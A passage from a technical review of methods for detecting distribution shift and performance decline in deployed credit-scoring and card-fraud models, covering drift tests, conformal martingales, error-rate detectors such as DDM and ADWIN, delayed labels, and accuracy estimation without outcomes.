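| 50 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200 cases. Sampling noise explains the result for batches of 50, but not the 29 days for batches of 100 or the 12 for batches of 150. Sparse bins are a likely cause of those. Several Adult Income features have one dominant value and many rare ones, so a small batch often contains no cases from some bins, and software has to replace the zero with a small number. If a bin with 4% of the reference cases is empty and the software enters 0.01%, that bin alone adds 0.24 to PSI. If this is the cause, the threshold of 200 is specific to this dataset and software, and a scorecard with ten well-filled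 bins would need fewer cases.

In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. For the 20-year shift, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and the logistic regression on 46%. MMD raised no alarms for any of the four shifts. Singh attributes this to the default kernel settings, but the scale of the features may matter more. Adult Income includes a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh describes the preprocessing without mentioning any rescaling. Without it, a 20-year change in age would hardly affect the distance between two people's records.

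The paper is a single-author preprint, and its claims about the Bonferroni correction do not match its tables. It reports substantially fewer false alarms with the correction, but the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical for every detector at every batch size. No figures support the claimed loss of sensitivity, because the table of detection rates contains only uncorrected tests. The corrected significance level is given as 0.007 but should be 0.0036, and MMD and LSDD don't need a correction for 14 features because each tests all of them at once.

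The uncorrected results also look suspicious. Across all batch sizes and seeds, MMD raised alarms on 9 of 1,500 unchanged days. A test at the 5% level should have raised alarms on about 75 of those days, and a test at the 0.7% level on about 10. Perhaps both rows come from the stricter setting. The experiment supports the older point that PSI with a fixed limit is unreliable in small batches, but it is poor evidence on how KS and MMD compare or on the drawbacks of a correction.

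### Tests that allow unlimited looks

A Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests in advance, but a fraud monitor runs indefinitely. Simulation is one practical alternative. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calibrates the alarm threshold by running 50 unchanged data streams through the whole monitoring process and recording the largest KS statistic in each. This accounts for repeated testing, but only over a monitoring period of the length simulated.

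Another approach gives a guarantee for any length of time. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a game in which a gambler bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with one unit of money. For each new case, let p be the share of reference scores below the new score. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing p, the gambler chooses a stake η, positive to bet on high scores and negative to bet on low ones, and the result multiplies the money:

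$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left(1 + \eta_t\left(p_t - \tfrac12\right)\right)$$

The average multiplier is 1 when nothing has changed, so no strategy can expect a profit. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance of ever becoming rich by luck:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha$$

An operator who raises an alert when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even after checking every payment for ten years. Statisticians call M a conformal test martingale when the bets are on ranks of this kind. Its value at any moment is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed.

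The false-alarm guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this condition for its version of the test. Card payments that follow a weekly pattern violate the condition even when fraud has not changed.

The test can also be slow to detect a change that comes late. Suppose the gambler always stakes η = 1 and, after a change, every new score ranks above exactly 75% of the reference sample. The money grows by 25% per case and reaches 20 after 14 cases. But constant bets lose money while nothing changes. After 100 unchanged cases, the gambler typically has about 0.01 left and needs 34 cases to reach 20. After 1,000 unchanged cases, the gambler needs about 216. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divide the initial money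 among many gamblers who start at different times, so some still have their full share when the change comes. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the unchanged period, and they prove that no method with this guarantee can do fundamentally better. After 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged cases, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods.

In the standard version, each new case joins the reference sample, so after a change the sample fills up with changed cases and later ones look normal. If the operator keeps the sample fixed, the test can win bets even when nothing has changed, because unchanged cases will rank too high against a sample that happened to come out low. Liu and colleagues describe a method, published by Shaer and colleagues in 2026, that deducts the reference sample's margin of error from every bet. At 95% confidence, a standard formula for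 this margin gives 0.043 for 1,000 reference cases, so the average rank has to rise from 0.5 to above 0.543 before a bet wins. With 20 reference cases the margin is 0.30, and few changes are large enough to exceed it.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each possible next rank, given the ranks so far. Kuang and Xia tested this method and the penalized one on heavily corrupted photographs, with only 20 clean ones for reference. Their method detected the corruption in 80% of trials within 28 images, while the penalized one did not reach 80% within 5,000.

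Their work also shows two limits of such tests. First, a bet on high or low ranks earns nothing if a distribution spreads out equally on both sides. In simulations where the standard deviation rose by half, such bets almost never led to detection within 1,000 cases, while a bet on distance from the middle almost always did. Second, a small reference sample limits detection however long the test runs. With 100 reference cases and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in a normal distribution, no test that keeps the 5% guarantee for every possible distribution can have more than a 64% chance of ever detecting the change.

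Prinster and colleagues also describe a version with a weaker guarantee, which many operators could accept. It controls the average time to a false alarm, which they set to at least 20,000 cases. For a card issuer with 1,000 payments a day, that could mean a false alarm about every 20 days, which seems tolerable compared with the number of alerts its investigators already handle.

### Detectable and harmful shifts

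A test can correctly detect that the inputs changed even though the model works as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects, with views from one side as the reference sample and views from the other side as the new data. The tests detected the difference, but the image classifier was no less accurate on the new views. The researchers also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of a handwritten-digit dataset, which were supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes slanted slightly differently, but this had no important effect.

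Such alerts become more common in large batches, as they did with the chi-square limits for PSI. In one of its tests, DataEval therefore treats any batch of more than 75 cases as if it had 75, so an alert requires a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. This prevents the most trivial alerts, but a shift of that size may still be harmless, and the test may miss smaller shifts that cause harm.

Anytime-valid tests have the same weakness. Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a medical spending dataset after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases. Their model gave a range for each person's outcome that was meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the change, the ranges contained the true value more often than before, but a standard martingale test still raised an alarm. *WATCH* avoids this by reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones and raising an alarm only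 if the model's errors still look unusual. It therefore needs the true outcomes, which a lender would have to wait a year to learn.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a check that needs fewer labels. An expert labels only the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, and compares these labels with the model's predictions. The number of labels required was between 0.1% and 1% of the sample size. A malware analyst could inspect ten such files in an afternoon, but no expert can label loan applicants this way, because it isn't yet known whether they will default.

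Tests can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran conformal test martingales 50 times on a label shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and only a small fraction of the runs detected it. An operator can instead test whether the model's predictions have become less certain. According to DataEval, this avoids alerts about input changes that don't affect the model. This test fails when the model is confidently wrong, as it would be about a malicious file that closely imitates a harmless app.

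In all of this work, a harmful shift is one that makes the model's predictions worse overall. The change in the earlier card issuer example would count as benign, because wrong declines moved from one customer group to the other but their total stayed the same.

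## Detecting a rising error rate

An operator who knows the true outcomes can count the model's mistakes instead of monitoring its inputs. The simplest performance monitors score each case as 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and raise an alarm when 1s become more frequent.

Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard types of model on stretches of past data from 32 datasets in healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. They then tested each model on later dates and compared its error with its error just after training. Quality declined in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Researchers also find a decline when they test malware detectors on files in date order.

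### The drift detection method

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), proposed the drift detection method (DDM), which is still a standard baseline. After each labelled case, DDM updates the share of errors so far, p, and its standard error:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It also remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, and compares the current sum with two limits:

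$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min} \qquad \text{drift: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

At the warning level, the operator starts saving cases. If the error rate reaches the drift level, the operator trains a new model on the saved cases only. If the error rate falls back instead, the operator treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a classifier has been wrong in 100 of its first 1,000 cases. Then p is 0.10 and s is 0.0095, so the warning limit is 0.119 and the drift limit about 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 20% and errors arrive exactly as often as expected, the warning comes after about 106 further cases and the drift signal after about 240. By then p has risen only to 0.119, because the 1,000 earlier cases still make up most of the average. DDM reacts more slowly the longer the model has worked well. After 10,000 cases at 10%, the same jump takes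 about 640 cases to trigger the drift signal. These are labelled cases, so any wait for the true outcomes adds to the delay.

Gama and colleagues describe the two limits as confidence levels of 95% and 99%, but the real false alarm rates are different. DDM adds the current standard error to p before comparing it with the limits, so p only has to rise by about one standard error for a warning and two for a drift signal. DDM also repeats the comparison after every case, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of an ordinary 5% test repeated on a growing sample at every size from 20 to 100. The test raised at least one false alarm in about 23% of them.

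A lucky start makes a false alarm more likely. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% has about a 2% chance of making four or fewer errors in its first 100 cases. If it makes exactly four, DDM's drift limit is 0.099. If the classifier then makes errors at its true rate, DDM will signal drift about 300 cases later.

In the original experiments, DDM did well on changes that were easy to see. Gama and colleagues used eight artificial datasets with equally common classes, and in several of them every label flipped after 1,000 cases, so a perfect model would suddenly be wrong every time. On one of these, a neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. On the only dataset with gradual drift, DDM lowered the error rate from 23.3% to 22.5%.

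They also tried to predict price movements in an Australian electricity market from 45,312 half-hourly records. A decision tree trained on all earlier data had an error rate of 18.7% on the last day, and one trained on only the most recent year had an error rate of 12.5%. When DDM chose the training data, the error rate was 10.4%, as good as the best result they found by trying 134 different starting points. On a census dataset that should contain no drift, DDM never raised an alarm. They take this as evidence that DDM is robust to false alarms, but a single run is weak support for that claim.

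### EDDM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

Baena-García and colleagues published the early drift detection method (EDDM) in 2006 to catch gradual changes sooner. It tracks the number of cases between one error and the next. If p′ is the average gap so far and s′ its standard deviation, EDDM compares p′ + 2s′ with the highest value that this sum has reached:

$$\frac{p'_i + 2s'_i}{p'_{\max} + 2s'_{\max}} < 0.90$$

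EDDM gives a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and signals drift when it falls below 0.90. When errors slowly become more frequent, the gaps between them shrink, and EDDM can respond before the overall error rate has changed much. But the 0.90 threshold stays the same however few errors have occurred. After 100 errors at a constant rate of 10%, chance alone moves p′ + 2s′ by roughly 12%, so EDDM can easily raise a false alarm.

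The Page-Hinkley test goes back to work on industrial quality control in the 1950s. It adds up how far each result x (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) exceeds the average so far, minus a small allowance δ:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta\right), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t - \min_{j \le t} m_j > \lambda$$

While the error rate is steady, the allowance δ makes the sum drift downwards. After a lasting rise in errors, the sum climbs, and the test raises an alarm when the sum is λ above its lowest point. The test suits sudden, lasting changes. It can miss a very slow one, because the average rises along with the errors. Lowering λ makes false alarms much more frequent. With a known error rate of 10% and δ = 0.005, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in roughly 450,000 cases for λ = 50 and one in about 11,000 for λ = 20.

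ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keeps a window of recent results and changes its length. It considers the possible ways to cut the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by at least

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}, \quad n = n_0+n_1$$

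it drops the older part and signals a change. Here δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. The user doesn't have to guess how quickly things will change, since the window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when it moves. A faster version checks only some of the cuts.

The table shows how many cases each detector needs to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 20%, again assuming that errors arrive exactly as often as expected.

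| Detector | After 1,000 cases at 10% | After 10,000 cases at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| EDDM | 190 | 1,900 |
| Page-Hinkley (δ = 0.005, λ = 50) | 710 | 540 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.05) | 1,580 | 730 |

A long stable period slows DDM and EDDM, because the old cases dilute the new ones, but it speeds up ADWIN, which keeps the two groups separate and compares them, so a more precise estimate of the old error rate helps. ADWIN's strict threshold is the biggest drawback when the change is small. After 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, a rise to 12% would never satisfy the condition above, whereas DDM would signal it after about 4,800 cases. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a less strict threshold that uses the variance of the results, which would reduce the two ADWIN figures in the table to about 670 and 410.

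The detectors in the table have different false alarm rates, so the table doesn't show which is best. A fairer comparison would first set them all to the same average number of cases between false alarms. Ackerman and colleagues point out that one false alarm in 100 cases may look acceptable in a short experiment but is too many if each alarm leads to retraining. They suggest that a rate like one in 5,000 may be necessary. For a card issuer with labels for 1,000 payments a day, the first rate would mean ten false alarms a day and the second would mean one every five days.

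### Alarms for harm above a tolerance

None of these detectors tests whether a rise in errors is large enough to matter. With enough data, ADWIN signals a rise in the error rate from 10.0% to 10.3%, and it also signals falls. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a different test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. It raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that the model's risk has grown by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. Risk here means the average loss, which can be the error rate or the average of any other bounded penalty.

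The test has two ingredients. From a labelled reference sample, the operator computes an upper bound U on the model's original risk. From the labelled cases that arrive after deployment, the operator computes a lower bound L on its current risk, which has to remain valid however often anyone looks at it. The alarm rule is

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any kind of drift, as long as the cases are independent.

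Using these bounds delays detection. In one of the paper's simulations with 1,000 reference cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. For a model with a measured error rate of 10%, the same margin and a tolerance of five points, the lower bound has to exceed 17.5%. If the true error rate is now 20%, even a one-off check would need nearly 1,000 new cases to put the lower bound above that level, and a bound that allows constant checking needs more.

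In their experiments, the test separated harmful changes from harmless ones. They gave a digit classifier images they had blurred, shifted or covered with a zigzag line, and set the tolerance at ten points. Only the shifted images consistently set off alarms, although a person would find them the easiest to read.

When the distribution keeps changing, the test tracks the average risk since deployment, so it is slow to detect a rising error rate in a model that has worked well for a long time. After 10,000 cases at 10% error, a jump to 20% takes another 10,000 cases to raise the average to 15%, which is longer than a bank would want to wait. One remedy that Podkopaev and Ramdas mention is to start a new test at every time step and act on the first alarm, but this controls only the average time to a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas,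 2023) applies a related method to the same problem, and on average it detects larger increases in risk sooner.

Later work has also tried to use fewer labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the cases for which no true label exists, then correct for its mistakes:

$$\text{estimated risk} = \text{machine risk}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\text{true risk} - \text{machine risk}\right)_{\text{labelled}}$$

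Suppose the deployed model is wrong in 12% of the unlabelled cases, judged by the second model's labels. On a small labelled sample, the second model's labels give an error rate of 11%, but the true labels give 15%. Adding this 4-point difference to the 12% gives an estimate of 16%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, though a better second model makes it more precise.

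The gains were modest. In an experiment with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step, an image classifier's error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the Podkopaev–Ramdas test, which used only the labelled images, at about step 800. A method without any labels raised no alarm. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered exam questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the same two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far above the usual 5%. The correction also requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of all cases. Card issuers mostly check the payments with the highest scores, so they would have to investigate some ordinary ones as well.

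### Which features are behind the errors

*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called TRIPODD, which tests each feature's contribution to the model's risk to find out which features are behind a rise in errors.

TRIPODD keeps an older and a newer window of labelled cases. It calculates the model's risk when the model sees only some of the features and the rest are set to zero. Then it adds one more feature and records how much the risk falls. If R^S is the risk with the features in set S, the contribution of feature k is

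$$R^{S} - R^{S \cup \{k\}}$$

The method computes this for many sets S in both windows and takes the largest difference between the old and new contributions. It then pools the two windows, reshuffles them 100 times and repeats the calculation each time to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. Any feature whose difference exceeds the resulting limit counts as part of the explanation. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, so for models with many features TRIPODD uses a random selection of sets.

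In one test, the correct answer at first depended on whether exactly one of two yes-or-no features was present, or else on a third feature. Later the second feature stopped mattering. TRIPODD identified both features whose role had changed, while two methods that test only the inputs identified neither. In another test, the drift came from newsgroup readers whose interest shifted from space to medicine, and TRIPODD picked out words related to both subjects.

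Panda and colleagues say that their method, TRIPODD, consistently gives the best accuracy, but their results are more mixed. In tests where each detector decided when to retrain a model, TRIPODD led to 77.6% accuracy on the electricity data, compared with 74.5% for ADWIN and 73.4% for DDM. On airline delay data, a detector based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test led to 59.7%, compared with 57.2% for TRIPODD. The comparison also favours detectors that raise many alarms, because the experiment doesn't penalise retraining.

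A bank would need to interpret TRIPODD's output carefully. An income of zero is not the same as an unknown income, so setting features to zero can create applicants who don't exist. TRIPODD can also signal when the total error rate has not risen, for instance if one feature has become more useful and another less so. It identifies the features whose contribution changed, but someone still has to find out why.

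### When frauds are rare

All the error counts so far treat every mistake alike. This fails badly for card fraud, where only about 0.2% of payments are fraudulent. Suppose a model checks 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent. It catches 120 frauds, misses 80 and wrongly flags 100 honest payments, which gives 180 errors, a rate of 0.18%. If a fault in the data feed then gives every payment a low score, the model misses all 200 frauds and flags no payments, but its error rate rises only to 0.20%.

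DDM would never signal this change if errors arrived as expected. After the first 100,000 payments, its drift limit is 0.22%, and the sum it tracks stays below that. If the model had originally raised 400 false alerts instead of 100, the change would look like an improvement, because the error rate would fall from 0.48% to 0.20%.

The remedy is to count errors only among the frauds. The miss rate jumps from 40% to 100%, and DDM signals drift after about 27 missed frauds, or about 13,500 payments. An operator can apply the same detectors to any other subset, such as the customers of one age group, but detection takes longer for smaller subsets.

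Panda and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by making one class rarer than the other in two artificial data streams. DDM detected every drift in the balanced versions but only about 30% in the unbalanced ones, where ADWIN and TRIPODD still detected all of them. That favours ADWIN over DDM, but ADWIN would still fail in the fraud example, where the overall error rate hardly moves. The real datasets in this comparison cover subjects such as weather, flights and electricity, but not loans or card payments.

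### Ranking and calibration in lending

Lenders rarely count right and wrong predictions, because a scorecard produces a probability. If it gives an applicant a 5% chance of default and the applicant defaults, the scorecard was not necessarily wrong. Lenders therefore measure discrimination and calibration instead.

Discrimination is the ability to rank risky borrowers above safe ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Many banks rescale it to the Gini coefficient:

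$$\text{Gini} = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

A Gini of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual default rates.

A model can keep one of these qualities and lose the other. The toy scorecard from the first section predicts a default rate of 8% for applicants with a short credit history and 2% for the rest. The table shows both measures for each type of drift.

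| Type of drift | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| At development | 5% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Covariate shift | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0.15 |
| Label shift | 5.1% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Concept drift | 5% | 7% | 0.38 |

Under label shift, twice as many borrowers default as the scorecard predicts, so the bank charges too little interest and holds too little capital. The Gini does not change, because it depends only on how the scores of defaulters compare with the scores of everyone else. Under concept drift, the Gini improves because short histories have become a stronger sign of risk, which makes the scorecard's ranking more accurate even though its probabilities are less so. Under covariate shift, the Gini falls by half because most applicants now have a short history and so differ less from one another. The scorecard still gives every applicant the correct probability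 of default, so a bank that rebuilt it in response to the lower Gini would gain nothing.

Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues (2025) rely on AUC alone in *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers*. They studied models that predict loan defaults, using data from Central Asia, Azerbaijan and Jordan in which 2% to 12% of borrowers defaulted. They compared AUC before and after shocks such as armed conflicts. Their stability score starts at 1 and falls as AUC moves in either direction. The label shift in the table leaves AUC unchanged, so it would get a perfect score even though losses had doubled. Most of the team work for zypl.ai, whose software generates the synthetic training data they recommend as protection against such shocks.

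To check calibration, banks use back-testing, which compares predicted defaults with those that occurred once the outcome period is over. They do this for each rating grade, since too high a prediction in one grade can hide too low a prediction in another. Suppose a grade has 1,000 borrowers with a predicted default rate of 5%, and 70 of them default instead of the expected 50. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation is

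$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 6.9$$

The excess of 20 is almost three standard deviations, and the bank would conclude that the model underestimates risk.

But borrowers do not default independently, because a recession or the closure of a large employer hits many of them at once. If the defaults of any two borrowers have a correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 6.9 to about 23, which puts 70 defaults well within the normal range. Adding more borrowers hardly helps, because they all live through the same economy. The bank needs outcomes from several years to tell whether extra defaults come from a bad model or a bad year.

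## Monitoring when the true outcomes arrive late or never

Performance monitors in lending are always out of date. Suppose a bank tracks each loan for twelve months to see whether it defaults, and reports once a year on the loans it granted in one calendar year. The outcomes for 2025 are complete only at the end of 2026, when the average loan is 18 months old. If P(Y|X) changed in January 2025, the bank will have used an outdated scorecard for two years before it has a full year of evidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* puts the label delay for defaults at 12 to 36 months.

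Card fraud labels arrive sooner, but still take one to six months at the payment network Mastercard, according to *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The delay comes from investigations, customer disputes and chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute). *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* points out that the delay has an upper limit in theory, because card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks.

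Early labels can also mislead, because a fraud that the model catches gets its label sooner than one it misses. Suppose the model catches 120 of 200 frauds and misses 80. Investigators confirm the 120 within days, but after a month customers have reported only 40 of the 80 that the model missed. The measured miss rate is then 40 out of 160, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%. An operator who knows that half of missed frauds are normally reported within a month can double the 40 and recover the true rate. This correction fails if customers start to report frauds faster or more slowly than before.

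### Outcomes that nobody will observe

However long a lender waits, it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid or defaulted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes become known. If the lender in the toy scorecard example turned down everyone with a short credit history, it would see a 2% default rate among its borrowers whether the rate for applicants with short histories was 8%, 12% or 1%.

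Payments have the same problem at several stages. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, explains that a fraud label exists only if the issuer authorised the payment, somebody reported the fraud and enough time has passed. Even then the label may be wrong. In one of the datasets that Sethi and colleagues used, the issuer had declined about half of all transactions. Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, argues that missing and corrupted information of this kind, more than any weakness in the models, explains why fraud detection has improved only slowly. (Labels that record past unfair decisions are a separate problem.)

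Investigators' checks are also selective, because they cover only the payments that the model flagged. Suppose they check 100 cards a day and find 37 that criminals have used. If a new type of fraud appears and the model gives it low scores, it may not change which 100 cards are checked, and investigators would still find 37. Customer disputes would then be the first sign of the new fraud, weeks later.

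### A hundred cards a day

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues built their experiments around these constraints at a time when most research assumed that every payment had a correct label by the next day. They used two sets of online payments by European cardholders, 21.8 million from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. In the simulation, investigators checked the 100 cards with the most suspicious payments each day and labelled all recent payments on them. Every other label arrived a week later.

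They trained one classifier only on the investigators' labels and another only on the delayed labels, then averaged the two fraud probabilities. The table compares this method with the alternatives on the 2014–15 data. In the last row, the classifier learns from the correct labels of all payments in the past week, but no real bank has all those labels.

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked | AUC |
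|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| All labels from the past week | 30 | 0.96 |

The separate classifiers found almost 50% more fraudulent cards than the pooled one. With labels delayed by a week, the classifier found five fewer fraudulent cards a day than the one in the last row. With a delay of 15 days, the gap was seven cards (24 instead of 31). At that delay, a classifier that was never retrained found 23, one fewer than a classifier retrained daily on delayed labels, although the difference was larger in the 2013–14 data (20 and 24). A delay of one or two weeks is optimistic compared with the months that Sethi and colleagues report.

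In the table, the classifier trained only on investigators' labels has the worst AUC but is the second best at finding fraudulent cards among the 100 that are checked, so a bank that monitored AUC would choose the wrong model. Counting the fraudulent cards found among those checked also has a drawback, because the count rises and falls with the amount of fraud. In this data it peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. A monitor that tracked it could raise an alarm only because fraud had fallen.

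*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) keeps the two classifiers from this design and adds active learning, in which the system selects some payments for labelling. In *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues compare 13 models on more than 50 million payments to study whether a model that keeps learning from new frauds loses its ability to recognise old ones. This work is mostly about keeping a model up to date, so an operator who wants to know how well the current model is performing needs a different method.

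### Estimating accuracy from the scores

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses the model's own probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. Suppose four applicants have default probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model predicts a default whenever the probability is above 0.5. It predicts that the first three will default and the fourth will repay. If the probabilities are calibrated, these predictions are correct with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, so the expected accuracy is

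$$\frac{0.9+0.8+0.6+0.7}{4} = 0.75$$

The same numbers can be used to estimate other measures, such as precision. Of the three predicted defaults, the expected number of real ones is 2.3, so the estimated precision is about 77%. An operator can compute these estimates on the day the applications arrive, even for declined applicants.

The method depends on calibrated scores. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that the average score equals the true rate of correct predictions if the scores are calibrated on current data, but notes that a calibration fitted on older labels may not hold after drift. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses the same method and states the assumption that there is no concept drift.

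Each score is a fixed function of the applicant's inputs, and the estimate is an average of quantities computed from those scores. If only P(Y|X) changes, the distributions of the inputs and scores stay the same, so the estimate changes only by chance. Suppose the true default probabilities of the four applicants fall to 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 because the government has started to support struggling borrowers. The model still produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The estimate remains 0.75, but the expected accuracy is now (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7)/4, or 0.55.

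The toy scorecard shows the same pattern. Its default probabilities are all below 0.5, so it predicts that everyone will repay, and its accuracy is the share of borrowers who do.

| Type of drift | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At development | 95% | 95% |
| Covariate shift | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Label shift | 94.9% | 90% |
| Concept drift | 95% | 93% |

CBPE estimates performance exactly under covariate shift, whereas PSI measures only the size of the shift. CBPE overestimates performance under the other two kinds of shift.

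Average thresholded confidence (ATC) relies less on calibrated scores. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to choose a confidence threshold on labelled reference data so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. For example, if the model is wrong in 10% of reference cases, and 10% of those cases have a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 16% of new cases then fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 16%. On image and language benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

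These estimates can still be far off. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) used several methods to estimate sensitivity (the share of each class that the model finds) and precision on altered photographs. Estimates from uncorrected confidence were off by 40 percentage points on average, those from ATC by 17, and those from a version with class-specific confidence scores by 8.5. An error of 8.5 points would be too large for a bank that wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%. ATC also uses only scores, so its estimate doesn't change when only P(Y|X) changes.

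Importance weighting starts from the labelled reference cases and gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Under covariate shift, the weight of a case is

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

In the toy example, the share of short histories rises from 50% to 80%, so each short history in the reference sample counts 1.6 times and each long one 0.4 times. The reference error rates are 8% for short histories and 2% for long ones, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 8% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%, which is correct. The method needs reference cases of every type that now arrives. If a lender has never before accepted a student, the reference sample contains no student cases to weight.

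Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used importance weighting in training to correct for investigators' selective labelling, but the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 checks fell from 32 to 26. The payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be checked, so the correction gave the lowest weights to the most useful examples. They also switched to a different type of random forest for this test, which may explain part of the fall. The correction worked when they selected the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

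### One set of inputs, two default rates

All these estimates rely on an assumption about how the data changed, and no better method could avoid this. Garg and colleagues prove that the reference data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only under assumptions strong enough to determine the new P(Y|X). Knowing P(Y|X) is enough to make the best possible predictions, so estimating the accuracy of any given model is in general as hard as building the ideal one.

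A small shift in the toy scorecard is enough to show the problem. Suppose the share of applicants with short histories rises from 50% to 51.6%, and the lender has no outcomes yet. If this is covariate shift, each type of applicant is as risky as before and the default rate is

$$0.516 \times 8\% + 0.484 \times 2\% \approx 5.1\%$$

If it is label shift, defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. At development, 80% of defaulters had short histories, compared with 48.4% of those who repaid. For a default rate π, the share of short histories is therefore

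$$0.80\,\pi + 0.484\,(1-\pi) = 0.516$$

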